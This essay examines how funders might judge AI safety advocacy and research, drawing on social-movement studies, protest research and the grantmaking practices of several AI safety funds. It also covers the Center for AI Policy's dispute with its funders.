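The nonprofit Future of Life Institute published the open letter *Pause Giant AI Experiments* in March 2023. The letter's diagnosis was that AI companies were racing to build systems that nobody could understand or control. Its remedy was for every company to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4 for at least six months, with a government moratorium if they would not. To motivate readers, it warned that people might lose control of their civilisation and noted that society had paused other dangerous technologies before. The letter drew attention and more than 30,000 signatures, but the leading companies did not stop.

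The reminder about earlier pauses may have been more useful than it looks. In the American nuclear disarmament movement of the 1980s, Benford found that activists who stressed the severity and urgency of the threat came to feel less able to do anything about it. They made up for this by appealing to duty. A campaign about human extinction runs the same risk, and a funder could check for it by asking a film's viewers whether they think their own actions would make a difference.

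A campaign can also frame a problem persuasively and still be wrong about it. According to Benford and Snow, people find a frame credible when the movement's actions match its words, when events seem to support its claims and when its speakers have standing. Peace groups therefore invited former defence insiders such as Daniel Ellsberg to speak at rallies. But audiences differ in which events they accept as support. Benford and Snow's example is the Heaven's Gate cult, whose members killed themselves because they believed a spacecraft was following a comet.

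### Clear demands and local victories

According to Polletta and Chen (2011), clear, focused and coherent frames are more likely to persuade people to join a cause. There is much less evidence that they help a movement achieve its goals. Benford and Snow knew of many case studies but only one systematic study of how much framing helped movements achieve their goals. They singled out research on feminism in the Czech Republic as one of the few studies of a frame that failed. Explanations of why one side won a public argument were often circular, because researchers judged which frame was more resonant by which side had won.

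The one systematic study, by Daniel Cress and David Snow (the Snow of Benford and Snow), followed 15 organisations of homeless people in eight American cities. Their data, which Thiem documents in *Outcomes of Homeless Social Movement Organizations*, record whether each of six conditions was present: a viable organisation, disruptive tactics, sympathetic allies, support from the city, a clear diagnosis and a clear remedy. They also record which of four outcomes, if any, each organisation won (representation, resources, rights and relief).

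Cress and Snow used qualitative comparative analysis to look for combinations of conditions that successful organisations shared and unsuccessful ones lacked. They found six combinations that led to at least one kind of success. A strong diagnosis, a strong remedy or both appeared more consistently than any other condition, none of which appeared in more than three of the six. An organisation with a weak frame might blame "the government" for homelessness, while one with a strong frame might complain about conditions in the shelters and ask the people running them for specific improvements.

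Fifteen cases is a small sample for this method. Six yes-or-no conditions can combine in 64 ways, so at least 49 combinations matched no organisation, and reclassifying one group could change the result. Clear frames might also be a result of success, because a group already negotiating with officials knows exactly what to ask for. And a city sacrifices much less by improving a shelter than an AI company would by giving up its lead over a rival.

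Even so, the result is useful for judging inspirational framing. The data include two framing conditions, the diagnosis and the remedy, but do not measure how stirring the call to action was. The study therefore supports giving a campaign credit for a precise demand addressed to someone who can meet it, but not for a moving film.

A precise frame may attract fewer recruits. Gerhards and Rucht, who studied two West German protest campaigns, suggested that a frame covering more problems can attract more kinds of people if the problems plausibly belong together. An AI campaign could try this by combining job losses, children's safety and extinction. But other studies in Benford and Snow's review found that movements which broadened their frames had more internal disputes about ideological purity and organizational territory. A broad coalition may also find it harder to agree on one demand that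 an official could grant.

### Emotional and factual messages online

Attention is easier to measure than policy change because social media companies record so much of it. In *Channeling Hearts and Minds*, Bail, Brown and Mann (2017) studied advocacy groups on Facebook for a year and a half. They gave each group a free audit of its outreach in return for private data about its audience, and used software to measure emotional and rational language. The Society Pages' *Keeping Audiences Engaged on Social Media* (2018) reports that there were 200 groups, all concerned with autism or organ donation.

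Emotional messages started more conversation after a long stretch of rational debate, and rational messages did so after a long stretch of emotional debate. This pattern held after Bail and colleagues adjusted for 33 other factors. They attribute it to people picking up a style from one another until they tire of it, which makes the other style stand out. In a related study of autism groups, *Emotional Feedback and the Viral Spread of Social Media Messages*, Bail (2016) found that posts spread much further when organisations and users exchanged emotional language.

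Both studies are observational, so an unmeasured factor could explain part of the pattern. The larger study measured how many different people engaged with a group's posts each day, which would include people who left angry comments. For an organ donation group, a better measure would be how many people registered as donors.

If the same cycle occurs in AI debates, the best style for a campaign depends on what its audience has been reading lately. After months of frightening headlines, a dry technical report might get more attention than a frightening film. A funder who saw the film when such headlines were rare could easily overestimate how much attention it would get later.

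### Protest, news coverage and votes

In a 2020 study, Omar Wasow traced the effects of Black-led protests in the United States between 1960 and 1972, from newspaper coverage to elections. According to the Stanford Social Innovation Review, his analysis combined protest records, opinion polls, speeches in Congress, county election results and about 275,000 front-page headlines.

When protesters were peaceful, newspapers tended to write about civil rights, and they covered the protests more if police or vigilantes attacked the marchers. When protesters used violence, the coverage turned to riots and disorder, a pattern that held after Wasow accounted for police violence. The share of Americans who called civil rights the country's most important problem rose from about 5% in December 1962 to 48% in mid-1963, then fell almost as quickly.

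Wasow compared counties within 100 miles of a protest in the two years before a presidential election with similar counties that had no protest nearby. In counties that were at least 90% white, nearby peaceful protest raised the Democratic share of the vote by about 1.6 percentage points, while nearby violent protest lowered it by 2.2 to 5.4 points. Wasow used the Democratic vote to measure support for the movement's aims because the Democrats had by then become the party of civil rights.

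Places where protests turned violent may have differed from others in ways that also affected the vote, so Wasow used rainfall to estimate the effect of the violence. After the assassination of Martin Luther King in April 1968, 137 violent protests broke out, and they were less likely where it rained. By comparing wetter and drier counties, Wasow estimated that violent protests lowered the Democratic vote by 5.6 to 7.9 points in counties that were at least 90% white. Rain just before the assassination, or later in April when there were few protests, had no detectable relationship with the vote, which is a good sign that rain mattered because of its effect on the protests.

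The size of the effect is much less certain than its direction. A simpler comparison of counties for the same month put the loss at only 1.6 to 1.8 points. Neighbouring counties share the same weather, so one week of rain provides far fewer independent observations than there are counties. Wasow estimated that without the violence the Democrat, Hubert Humphrey, would have had about a 75% chance of beating Richard Nixon in 1968. That estimate assumes a loss of about 2 points in affected counties and depends on Nixon's very narrow leads in a few states.

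Violent protest does not always have this effect. Ryan Enos and colleagues found that the 1992 Los Angeles riot shifted local votes on some education-funding measures in a liberal direction. Enos also told the Stanford Social Innovation Review that racial attitudes have changed greatly since the 1960s, and that the destruction in that decade was far greater than in recent protests.

For a funder, the most transferable finding is probably that a movement's actions can determine which story the press tells, whatever its leaders say in speeches. Civil rights leaders chose Birmingham and Selma partly because they expected the local police to attack peaceful marchers in front of cameras. People worried about AI have a harder task because a future loss of control cannot be filmed, so pictures of their protests are likely to show only the protesters.

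### Can radicals help moderates?

Many movements contain both moderate and radical groups, and a funder who supports one may also affect the other. In *Radical Flank Effects*, Haines uses the title term for the ways radicals' actions help or harm the reputation and effectiveness of moderates. Radicals might make moderates look reasonable by comparison or discredit the whole movement.

Herbert Haines first studied this systematically in the civil rights movement, using outside donations as his measure. *An Imperfect Assessment of Movement Flank Actions* (Morgan, 1990) reviews his book, which covers the income of seven organisations, ranging from the moderate National Urban League to the Student Nonviolent Coordinating Committee (SNCC), from 1952 to 1970. Outside income rose for the moderates from 1957 and rose dramatically for the movement as a whole during the 1960s. After 1965 it fell for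 SNCC and the Congress of Racial Equality, the two most radical of the seven. Haines concluded that the radicals had helped increase the moderates' income.

This is weak evidence that radicals caused the increase. Forty-six percent of the income figures were estimated or missing. Peaceful marches, segregationist violence and other factors also raised the movement's public profile over the same years, and these could have increased donations on their own. Some of the moderates' later gains may also have been money that donors had withdrawn from SNCC and the Congress of Racial Equality, in which case the movement as a whole gained less than the moderates did. The analysis leaves out the income of the Black Panthers and the Black Muslims, two radical groups whose influence Haines thought important.

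Haines also noted that the major civil rights and anti-poverty laws of 1964 and 1965 met long-standing demands of moderate organisations, and that Congress passed them during a racial crisis. This fits both the theory that politicians chose the moderate option to avoid a radical one and Wasow's finding that peaceful protest moved the press and Congress towards civil rights.

Experiments can separate these explanations, at least for public opinion. *Radical flanks of social movements can increase support for moderate factions* (Simpson, Willer and Feinberg, 2022) reports two online experiments with 2,772 people in total. Participants read about an activist group, whose tactics and aims the researchers varied at random, and then about a second, moderate group that was the same for everyone. In the animal rights experiment, the first group either held peaceful demonstrations or used tactics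 such as blocking traffic and covering delivery trucks in blood. In the climate experiment, the radical version of the group damaged fossil fuel companies' property and threw stones at employees' cars.

| Support for the moderate group | After reading about a peaceful group | After reading about a group with radical tactics |
|---|---|---|
| Animal rights | 5.01 | 5.25 |
| Climate (different scale) | 69.3 | 73.2 |

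Both differences are about 0.14 standard deviations, which is small. Radical tactics made the moderate group seem less extreme, and participants then identified with it more. Radical aims had little or no effect. For example, the moderate climate group was no more popular when the other group demanded an end to all fossil fuels within a year than when it allowed 15 years.

In the animal rights experiment, the radical group's tactics reduced its own support by about one point, four times what the moderates gained. Support for climate policies and people's intentions to eat less meat did not change. The experiments therefore show that radicals can help a moderate organisation without advancing the cause.

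Simpson and colleagues acknowledged that their design favoured a positive result, because people read about the two groups one after the other and had little time to lump them together. In real politics, opponents try to lump them together, which may explain why violence hurt the Democrats in Wasow's data even though radical tactics helped moderates in the experiments. In 1968, Nixon ran on law and order against the party that voters associated with civil rights.

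An AI safety funder shouldn't expect radical flanks to help much. The possible benefit to moderates is small, stone-throwing can injure people, and voters may blame everyone who seems to be on the same side. But if one organisation affects how people see another, as the theory holds, a funder who judges each grant separately will miss some of the benefits and harm.

### How funders change the movements they support

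A movement's frame can come from its donors as well as its members. Valocchi, whose research Benford and Snow describe, found that the civil rights movement's emphasis on rights and integration emerged from struggles over who controlled funding and whom political elites favoured or repressed, rather than winning out because it resonated best.

The National Association for the Advancement of Colored People (NAACP) had campaigned against lynching and other racial violence, but after 1930 it turned to the legal campaign against segregated schools for which it is now famous. In *The Price of Civil Rights*, Francis (2019) argues that historians cannot explain this change without looking at the NAACP's biggest funder, the American Fund for Public Service, usually called the Garland Fund. HistPhil's *Do Foundations Co-opt Civil Rights Organizations* (2015) concludes that the fund failed to listen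 to the NAACP's Black leaders, who considered protection from violence more urgent.

It is hard to say whether the change was a mistake. The schools campaign led to *Brown v. Board of Education*, the 1954 Supreme Court ruling against school segregation. The Senate had already blocked an anti-lynching bill in 1922, so the NAACP had its own reason to look for a fight it could win. But nobody knows what a well-funded campaign against racial violence would have achieved in those decades. The people living with that violence also had more right than a foundation to decide which problem came first.

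Poor organisations may be especially exposed to this kind of pressure. *Mobilization at the Margins* (Cress and Snow, 1996), an earlier study of the same 15 homeless groups, found that benefactor organisations influenced both whether a group remained viable and which tactics it used.

Foundations can also create a field around a solution they like. Tim Bartley's *How Foundations Shape Social Movements* (2007) describes how several American foundations coordinated their grants in the 1990s to build up forest certification, in which independent inspectors approve timber from well-managed forests. The foundations supported certification bodies and brought environmental groups into the project, including some that protested against retailers. The protests continued, but the funding connected them to a remedy the foundations had helped choose, so a retailer under pressure could respond by buying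 certified wood.

Protesters supplied pressure and certifiers supplied a specific remedy, and neither would have been as effective alone. But Bartley's study explains how the field grew, not whether it saved forests. It also suggests caution about agreement within a movement. If one funder pays ten AI safety groups and all ten favour the same policy, a newcomer may mistake the funder's opinion for ten independent ones. This could easily happen without anyone intending it, because so much of the money in AI safety comes from Coefficient Giving.

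### Judging advocates instead of campaigns

Steven Teles and Mark Schmitt argued in *The Elusive Craft of Evaluating Advocacy* (2011) that problems like these usually prevent funders from evaluating a single advocacy project, so funders should evaluate the advocates instead.

They base their argument on how politics works. Many organisations push for the same law, so it is hard to know which of them made a difference. Luck can defeat a good campaign or rescue a poor one. Opponents learn, so a tactic that worked once may fail the next time. An organisation may also spend years on ideas that go nowhere until a crisis or an election makes them possible. A funder who checks for results after two years would therefore often reward organisations that were lucky and penalise those whose work needed more time.

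The American health-care law of 2010, for example, nearly failed that January, when Republicans won a Senate seat in Massachusetts. If a few members of Congress had then changed their minds, the same advocates with the same plans would have looked like failures.

Teles and Schmitt therefore wanted funders to ask whether an organisation can adapt, whether it has influence with the people who matter, and how it has performed over a long period. They also recommended looking at a whole portfolio of grants, as in hits-based giving. They saw evaluation as a craft that depends on trained judgement, political knowledge and a network of trusted contacts.

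#### Does this let charisma back in?

Inspirational rhetoric can influence evaluators too. An evaluator who asks around about an organisation will hear about its reputation, and a founder who has impressed funders has probably impressed their friends as well. Broad claims appealed to the Gates Foundation's reviewers even when applicants' names were hidden, and meeting advocates in person gives an evaluator even more to be swayed by.

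Track records offer partial protection, but advocates win too rarely for funders to learn much from them. Suppose a skilled advocate wins 30% of campaigns and a mediocre one wins 15%, and a funder thinks a particular advocate is equally likely to be either. If the advocate has won three campaigns out of ten, the chance that they are skilled rises only from 50% to about 67%. Few people working on AI policy have completed even ten campaigns. Funders therefore have to base the rest of their judgement on something else, and reputation is the easiest source.

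Still, the objection isn't a reason to prefer project-by-project evaluation, which would have to judge the same advocate on one campaign instead of ten. Charisma is also part of an advocate's job, so a funder should not ignore it altogether, but should judge it by its effect on the people the advocate has to persuade. A founder who impresses donors in San Francisco may fail to persuade a committee chair's staff in Washington.

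A funder can check this by speaking separately to legislative staff, rival organisations and opponents about particular events, such as whether the advocate's memo changed the wording of a bill, or whom the staff called when they had a technical question. An opponent who admits that an organisation hindered them is more credible than an ally who shares its funder. The funder can also write down what each organisation expects to achieve in the next two years, including contacts and drafts as well as laws, and check those forecasts against the results before renewing the grant.

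## How AI safety funders decide, and what critics say of it

Teles and Schmitt advised funders to rely on trained judgement, and most AI safety funders already do. A grantmaker typically reads a short proposal, asks people who know the applicant, and forms an overall opinion. Funders differ in how many people an applicant has to convince, which affects how much one person's enthusiasm can influence whether a project is funded.

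### How many people an applicant has to convince

In early 2019 the Long-Term Future Fund (2019) chose its grants by independent voting and group discussion. It later assigned each application to one principal investigator, who scored it from −5 to +5. Other fund managers could add scores, and the fund made the grant if the average passed a threshold, which was between 2.0 and 2.5 for some time and then rose to 2.9.

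Under this system, one enthusiast can lift a project that two colleagues only like, since scores of 5, 2 and 2 average 3.0. One manager who expects harm can also stop a project that two others love, since scores of 5, 5 and −3 average 2.3. If nobody else scores an application, the investigator decides alone.

The managers also had to work quickly. Bergal, Zhang and colleagues reported that the Long-Term Future Fund paid out $12.16 million in 327 grants between January 2022 and April 2023, or about $37,000 per grant. It accepted 37.4% of applications, which implies roughly 870 decisions in 16 months, and most of its managers had other jobs. When its income became uncertain, the fund put on hold roughly the bottom 40% of the grants that had passed its threshold, so applicants also had to compete with others who had passed (Long-Term Future Fund, 2023).

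Manifund's regranting programme can fund a project when only one person is convinced by it. A donor gives budgets to individuals, called regrantors, who choose grants in line with the donor's aims. Manifund started the programme with about $2 million for six months. It took the model from the FTX Future Fund, which gave away money from the cryptocurrency exchange FTX until the exchange collapsed in 2022. The Future Fund had considered regranting a very promising way to find new people and projects, but finding them is only the first step towards good results. Young (2026), in *What concrete mistakes did we/people make around FTX regranting?*, worried that "freewheeling regranting" had returned. He asked which of the old grants had done the most harm, leaving aside the fraud at FTX.

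The Survival and Flourishing Fund uses a system called the S-process, in which several evaluators, called recommenders, estimate how valuable each additional dollar would be to a project. Software uses these estimates to simulate how the money would be spent, and the recommenders then discuss their disagreements and revise their numbers. Funders decide how much to defer to each recommender, and in one round the fund describes, they could also adjust the final grants. In 2025, twelve recommenders advised a single funder, Jaan Tallinn, according to the fund's *SFF-2025 S-Process Recommendations Announcement* (2025).

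Lightcone Commons, which opened in 2026, is a similar system that any funder can use. Its operator, Lightcone Infrastructure, also runs the online forum LessWrong. In *Lightcone Commons*, Habryka (2026) explained that evaluators rank projects by where the next dollar would do the most good, and that funders can rank projects, evaluators or both. When two funders want the same project, they share its cost in proportion to their budgets.

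Suppose one funder has $3 million and would pay up to $100,000 for a project, while another has $1 million and would pay up to $150,000. They split the first $100,000 three to one, and the second funder pays the last $50,000 alone, so each pays $75,000 in total.

Nobody on the platform can block someone else's grant. This suits hits-based giving, because an unusual project needs support from only one evaluator with a budget. But it removes the protection against harmful projects that comes from averaging evaluators' judgments. If ten evaluators each had a 10% chance of mistakenly backing a harmful project, and their mistakes were independent, there would be a 65% chance that at least one of them backed it. Evaluators can read and criticise each other's reasoning, which should prevent some of these mistakes. A funder worried about harm could also ask for the strongest objection to each large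 grant.

### Does the platform solve the problem of overselling?

Lightcone Commons tells funders that few proxies reliably separate good grants from bad ones, that even fewer are hard to game, and that applicants have an incentive to pitch themselves aggressively. Lightcone charges for help with this problem, so it has an interest in stressing it, but its warning matches what the theory of manipulable signals predicts.

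The application form does little to counter overselling. According to Lightcone Commons' *Apply for funding*, applicants must explain what they are working on, what they would do with the money and who is involved, and give some logistical details. They can structure the first three answers however they like. They are not required to say what the project has achieved or what would have happened without it. A short form saves small projects a lot of time, but it leaves evaluators to find that evidence themselves.

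Evaluators also have to persuade funders. They receive 2% of the money funders direct through them, on top of a 3% platform fee. Habryka suggests that a funder who doesn't already trust an evaluator spend about ten hours reading evaluations and watching recorded debates, rather than about 50 hours choosing projects directly. This is probably a good use of a busy donor's time. But a donor who watches a debate is again judging people partly by how well they speak, and an evaluator who is persuasive and wrong could misdirect far more money than a single applicant.

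Past predictions would be a better guide than debates. The platform encourages funders to give larger budgets to people whose earlier direct grants scored well in later evaluations. This feedback is useful, but it mostly measures whether evaluators agree, and they could all be wrongly impressed by the same project.

Habryka expected the first round to distribute $15 million to $25 million, and *Introducing Lightcone Commons*, a post by an evaluator, gave a figure of about $20 million. The platform has since announced that the grants are decided. One recipient is Mox, a community space in San Francisco, and Manifund's co-founder Austin Chen publicly thanked the funders and evaluators for supporting it. It will take years to learn whether the system chooses better grants than a single grantmaker would.

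### The Center for AI Policy's complaint

The sharpest criticism of AI safety funders came in 2025 from Jason Green-Lowe, who ran the Center for AI Policy. The Center lobbied the US Congress for strong laws against catastrophic risks from AI, including a licensing system for the most advanced models. It closed that year after the main funders declined to support it further. Green-Lowe therefore had an interest in showing that the funders had judged badly, but he also had direct experience of their procedures.

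He estimated that US AI governance had about three researchers for every advocate, and argued that the ratio should be reversed. He thought researchers had already produced good ideas, but almost nobody was turning them into bills and persuading lawmakers to pass them. He gave two explanations for the imbalance.

The first was the funders' backgrounds. Green-Lowe examined the public profiles of grantmaking staff at Open Philanthropy, Longview Philanthropy, the Long-Term Future Fund, the Survival and Flourishing Fund and Macroscopic Ventures. He found one clear expert in political advocacy, five borderline cases and ten people with a little political experience. Counting each borderline case as half an expert and each of the ten as 15% of one, he got the equivalent of five advocacy experts, compared with 19 researchers.

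The weights are rough, but researchers outnumber advocates however the five borderline cases are classified. The ratio is 2.2 to 1 if all five count as advocates and 8.6 to 1 if all five count as researchers. The census relied on public profiles, left out anonymous evaluators and counted some recent graduates as researchers, so the exact ratio means little.

It is harder to show that these backgrounds caused the funding pattern. Funders might have hired researchers because they had already decided to fund research. AI safety also began largely as a research field, which could explain both ratios. A better test would check whether grantmakers with political experience recommend funding more advocacy than colleagues within one organisation who lack that experience and read the same proposals.

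Green-Lowe's second explanation was that the funders decided informally. He had previously run grant competitions for homelessness services, in which applicants earned points for specific results under a written rubric. A housing programme could earn up to eight points for providing the apartments it had promised and up to three for enrolling its clients in health insurance. AI safety funders gave him nothing comparable. Open Philanthropy praised the Center's policy ideas but doubted its political skills and did not think its lobbying record made a compelling case. It concluded that the Center's counterfactual impact did not clear its especially high bar for advocacy groups, but it gave no scores and did not say where the bar was.

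Open Philanthropy had published a list of criteria for AI governance grants, including an applicant's theory of change, track record, strategic judgement and cost-effectiveness, so the charge that the funders had no written criteria goes too far. It said it weighed these factors "holistically". The Long-Term Future Fund gave each project a numerical score, but without a rubric. Green-Lowe is right that nobody told applicants how much each factor counted or how they had scored on it.

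### What the funders may have known

Neel Nanda, an AI safety researcher at Google DeepMind, said there was still reason to trust the funders, because outsiders usually can't tell whether an advocacy group is offending people, proposing unrealistic laws or taking attention away from better groups. The funders had seen the Center's case and turned it down, which Nanda took as evidence against the Center.

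This is sensible if the funders had such information. Green-Lowe replied that he would probably have accepted a specific criticism of that kind, but nobody had given him one. He said that one evaluator for the Survival and Flourishing Fund had mainly deferred to people in Washington, and that a manager at the Long-Term Future Fund did not know enough about the Center to hold a strong view. If several funders relied on the same few contacts, their refusals were much weaker evidence than five independent judgements would have been. But contacts in Washington may have spoken candidly only because the funders promised not to repeat what they said.

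A former staff member's account helps explain the refusals. The Center had hired too quickly, which put people in unsuitable roles and left gaps in technical expertise. Its staff disagreed about strategy, and two members of the founding team left early. Several people familiar with the funding world told the staff member that these failings, rather than opposition to advocacy, were the main reason the Center struggled to raise money. The staff member came to give the mistakes more weight, but still thought funders set the bar for advocacy too high and were biased towards research.

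The same account lists more than 406 meetings with congressional staff in two years, public support for about a dozen bills, and three cases in which an office accepted the Center's changes to a draft bill. When asked whether this work had reduced risk, the staff member said nobody really knew. Green-Lowe put the Center's cost at about $2 million, which is nearly $5,000 per meeting or about $670,000 per accepted change. Each figure assigns the whole budget to one activity, so they are useful mainly as a warning that the same organisation can look cheap or expensive depending on which proxy a funder chooses.

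Luke Muehlhauser, who led Open Philanthropy's work on AI governance, instead credited most concrete progress to dozens of people who had worked for years, mostly behind the scenes. His examples of progress included government AI safety institutes, the EU's draft code of practice, companies' safety policies and controls on chip exports. He thought that public argument might also be necessary, and that a lack of political will was the greatest barrier to reducing the risk.

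Muehlhauser's list deserves some weight because he had followed this work closely, but his organisation had helped pay for much of the field. His examples are all proxies. They also aren't clear evidence against the Center, because meeting congressional staff is behind-the-scenes work too. His argument mainly gives reason to doubt that public campaigns can succeed alone.

### Familiar work and inspiring work

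Judging by this dispute, funders may be less susceptible to inspiring pitches than the experiments on donors suggest. The Center spoke openly about catastrophe and asked for an ambitious law, and most of the big funders said no. If they had a bias, it was probably towards work they understood and people whose style they recognised. Discounting emotional language would not correct that bias, because a dry research proposal can also benefit from being familiar.

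Funders also had practical reasons to favour research. In the United States, donations to organisations that mainly lobby are not tax-deductible, and many foundations cannot fund them. Advocacy can also backfire by making AI safety a partisan issue or entrenching a bad law, whereas a weak research paper usually just wastes money.

Donors' preferences matter too. Muehlhauser acknowledged that Good Ventures, Open Philanthropy's main source of money, did not consider itself the right funder for some right-of-centre AI policy advocacy. His team recommended such projects to other donors, and he said the team was more short of good applicants than of money. An applicant proposing this kind of advocacy could have excellent evidence and still need a different donor.

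In October 2024, a LessWrong writer using the name 22tom went through Open Philanthropy's grants database and found $28 million for technical AI safety that year. Of this, 68% went to evaluations and benchmarks, which test what AI systems can do or how they behave. These tests produce visible results quickly, so their large share could reflect a preference for work that is easy to judge. But Open Philanthropy had invited proposals for benchmarks in late 2023, and that one decision may explain much of the share.

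Open Philanthropy's next large call for proposals, the *TAIS RFP* (2025), was broader, listing 21 areas of technical research. A star marked the funder's favourites, and a dagger marked areas where it would set a high bar. Peter Favaloro, who made technical grants there, said that the shortage of grantmakers had limited this funding too, though he was surprised at how few excellent projects were ready to fund.

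Some researchers believe that funders still prefer safe choices. *Dan Braun's Shortform* (Braun, 2026) says that "job and funding incentives are biased against research ambition". Buck Shlegeris, who leads Redwood Research, replied that ambition had probably made research into the inner mechanisms of AI models worse. He thought this research had drawn talented people away from better projects, and that its grand aims had encouraged careless claims of progress. Both views can be true, because funders can reject many good ambitious projects and still overfund a fashionable one.

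Funders also use inspirational framing. Coefficient Giving's *Project Tailwind*, a 2026 call for people to start new AI safety projects, warns of "critical, unsolved problems that no one owns" and tells the reader, "You could solve one." Hazell describes finding founders as part of a grantmaker's job, and this wording may well attract good ones. But it could also make their projects harder to assess later. A grantmaker who has recruited a founder with a stirring mission has a personal stake in believing the project will work, so someone else should probably decide whether to renew the grant.

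### Would scoring rubrics help?

Research in other fields supports structured decision-making. In 2000 William Grove and colleagues pooled 136 studies, mostly in medicine and psychology, that compared experts' overall judgements with predictions from a formula or fixed rule. The formulas were about 10% more accurate on average, and experts did clearly better in only a small minority of studies. In 2013 Nathan Kuncel and colleagues found a larger advantage for formulas in hiring. Ratings of candidates had a correlation of 0.28 with later job performance when experts combined the information in their heads, compared with 0.44 when a formula combined it.

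Experts tend to weigh the same facts differently from one case to the next, while a formula weighs them the same way every time and isn't affected by a candidate's charm. The weights don't need to be perfect. Robyn Dawes showed in 1979 that adding up the relevant factors with equal weights often beat expert judgement.

AI safety funders can get only part of this advantage. Researchers who study hiring know which factors are relevant because they can see who later did the job well, but nobody has comparable data on which AI safety projects reduced the chance of a catastrophe. A rubric written by former researchers might award points for citations and publications, and so preserve the preference Green-Lowe objected to while making it look objective.

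Written criteria don't guarantee agreement either. In 2018 Elizabeth Pier and colleagues asked 43 reviewers to assess 25 NIH applications using the agency's usual scoring system. Reviewers of the same application agreed no more than reviewers of different applications did. All 25 applications were good enough to have eventually won funding, so the reviewers might have agreed more about bad ones. Even so, a single reviewer's score near a funding threshold may be little better than chance.

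#### Would applicants game the scores?

One grantmaker told Green-Lowe that if funders counted meetings with Congress, advocates would schedule pointless ones. Green-Lowe answered that funders can also score the quality of the meetings. He argued that restaurants know what food inspectors check, and the easiest way to pass is to clean the kitchen.

The comparison works for homelessness services, where getting another person into a clean bed is itself the goal. It is weaker for AI policy, because a lobbyist can arrange an impressive meeting without making any law more likely. Frankel and Kartik's remedy of giving each measure less weight would help. A funder could also keep some criteria secret while disclosing others, and leave some checks unannounced.

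Green-Lowe proposed that funders score each factor, add up the points, and explain in writing if they chose to ignore the total. This seems worth adopting, because a funder who loved a film would have to say which criterion it satisfied, and other people could criticise the criteria.

Work on rubrics would cost a large funder little. Green-Lowe estimated that half a percent of Open Philanthropy's grants for AI governance, then over $100 million a year, would pay for at least $600,000 of it. Finding the staff time could be harder. A small fund that makes $37,000 grants could instead ask everyone the same five questions and have two people answer separately before they talk.

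Other funders differ in how far they set criteria in advance. Astralis Foundation's *Middle Powers and Transformative AI* (2026), a call for about $10 million of proposals, tells applicants what the foundation looks for and what it won't fund. Lightcone Commons lets evaluators work without a rubric. The Survival and Flourishing Fund had tried a lighter structure, in which an AI system used a checklist of seven features to suggest improvements to evaluators' notes. Habryka is replacing it because he dislikes the rubric-based approach and wants evaluators to have more freedom.

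Letting experts judge projects without fixed criteria allows them to use knowledge that such criteria would leave out, but it makes their mistakes harder to trace. The platform could test this trade-off by randomly assigning half of its evaluators to score the projects on five written criteria before ranking them. It could soon see whether these evaluators agreed with one another more than the other half did, and after a few years whether they had forecast the projects' results more accurately.

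### Funders who know their grantees

Personal contacts are useful in a small field because someone who has worked with an applicant may know much more than a proposal can reveal. Funders have sought these contacts openly. According to *Launching Lightspeed Grants*, Lightcone Infrastructure chose about five evaluators for their reasoning ability and for networks that included applicants and their referees. But an applicant outside those networks with an equally good project is harder to assess and easier to reject.

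Open Philanthropy warned in 2016 that its approach could leave decisions to "an intellectually insulated set of people". Under rules described by a manager at the Long-Term Future Fund, the fund's managers withdraw from decisions about romantic partners, and usually from those about close friends, colleagues and housemates. For weaker ties, they normally disclose the relationship and still take part. These rules guard against favouritism, but they can't do much about a group that shares the same assumptions.

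Pooling decisions could increase that risk. The first Lightcone Commons round included money from Tallinn, Dustin Moskovitz, the Long-Term Future Fund and the AI Risk Mitigation Fund. An applicant might otherwise have approached each of them separately. Habryka, who has also managed grants at the Long-Term Future Fund, selects all the evaluators except those whom funders bring. But funders can bring anyone they like, and the lack of a veto protects unpopular choices. The 2025 S-process likewise had separate tracks for fairness and freedom, each with its own evaluators.

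In Jacobin's *Effective Altruism Is Increasingly Just Funding Itself* (2026), Jacob Davis made the much broader charge that effective altruism now mainly supports its own members through conferences, think tanks and fellowships. Effective altruism is a movement to find the best ways of helping others, and many AI safety funders belong to it or grew out of it. By Davis's count, nearly $490 million of Coefficient Giving's roughly $840 million in grants in 2025 went to long-term and existential risk, compared with about $150 million for global health and development.

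In those figures, long-term risk makes up 58% of the total. In Coefficient's own figures, which cover more than $1 billion, AI safety alone makes up around 40%. Both shares are large, but they show which cause Coefficient favours, not whether the money goes to friends. Davis also argued that AI safety is no longer neglected, because investors value Anthropic at about $1.5 trillion. But Anthropic sells AI, so its valuation is little evidence of how much anyone spends on making AI safe.

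His stronger point is that some safety research has also made AI systems more capable. Funders may find it harder to conclude that a friend's project does harm. A month earlier, Olvera (2026) had defended the movement in *Effective Altruism is about asking questions*, citing the lives its health charities have saved and the variety of its members' views on AI. That answers the claim that effective altruists care only about themselves, but it does not address how they choose AI safety grants.

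Grant records could settle part of the argument. A researcher could start with Manifund's public database, check how many recipients had previously worked for a funder, an evaluator or another grantee, and compare their results with those of outsiders who received similar grants. Missing information would limit the study. For example, Manifund agreed not to name the donors behind its earlier AI safety regranting, and Chen has said he remains unhappy about that.

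The funders also share a financial risk. In *Open questions in AI safety grantmaking*, Chen (2026) asked how likely the leading AI companies are to lose around 80% of their value or revenue within two years. One person he consulted said that Anthropic's model Claude had estimated 10%, but would have guessed higher. Chen suspected that Tallinn and Moskovitz, like the companies' employees, have much of their wealth tied to AI. Another person suggested that safety funding might matter less after such a crash, because AI would advance more slowly. Even so, an organisation with five funders could lose most of its income at once.

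## Measured results of AI safety training and public communication

Funders argue about procedures partly because they have so few results. A donor interested in global health can look up GiveWell's estimate of what a dollar achieves at each charity it recommends, but AI safety has no public equivalent. Several people have tried to start one, mostly with numbers on online videos and training programmes, whose output is the easiest to count.

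### Attempts at a public evaluator

In *‘GiveWell for AI Safety’*, Lydia Nottingham (2025) described spending about 20 hours over a week trying to assess AI safety organisations. There were more than 50, too many to assess, so Nottingham sorted them by theory of change. Some work on checks that would stop companies from building or releasing unsafe AI, while others try to make the AI systems themselves safer. Nottingham chose the second kind and found 13 nonprofits concerned with AI far more capable than people. Six were publicly asking for donations, and Nottingham was unsure how to rank them.

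A donor often knows only what such an organisation says in its funding request and that it still needs money. The unmet need can put donors off, because they suspect that a larger funder has already looked and said no. That suspicion is reasonable but can be wrong. For example, Manifund gave the research group Timaeus a start-up grant several months before Open Philanthropy funded it.

Nottingham suggested that Manifund let experts post quick verdicts, such as "Right idea, wrong team", and that it ask applicants why other funders had not funded them. Both would be easy and useful, though they would provide opinions about projects rather than data on their results.

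People usually explain the lack of an evaluator by saying that results take years to appear and that projects can do harm. An evaluator would also have to choose a proxy before estimating anything, whereas GiveWell can start from trials that measured deaths. The richest donors have less need of a public service because Longview uses cost-effectiveness estimates to privately advise people who give more than $100,000 a year to AI safety. The researcher Nuño Sempere built some public models in 2021, but nobody turned them into a regular service.

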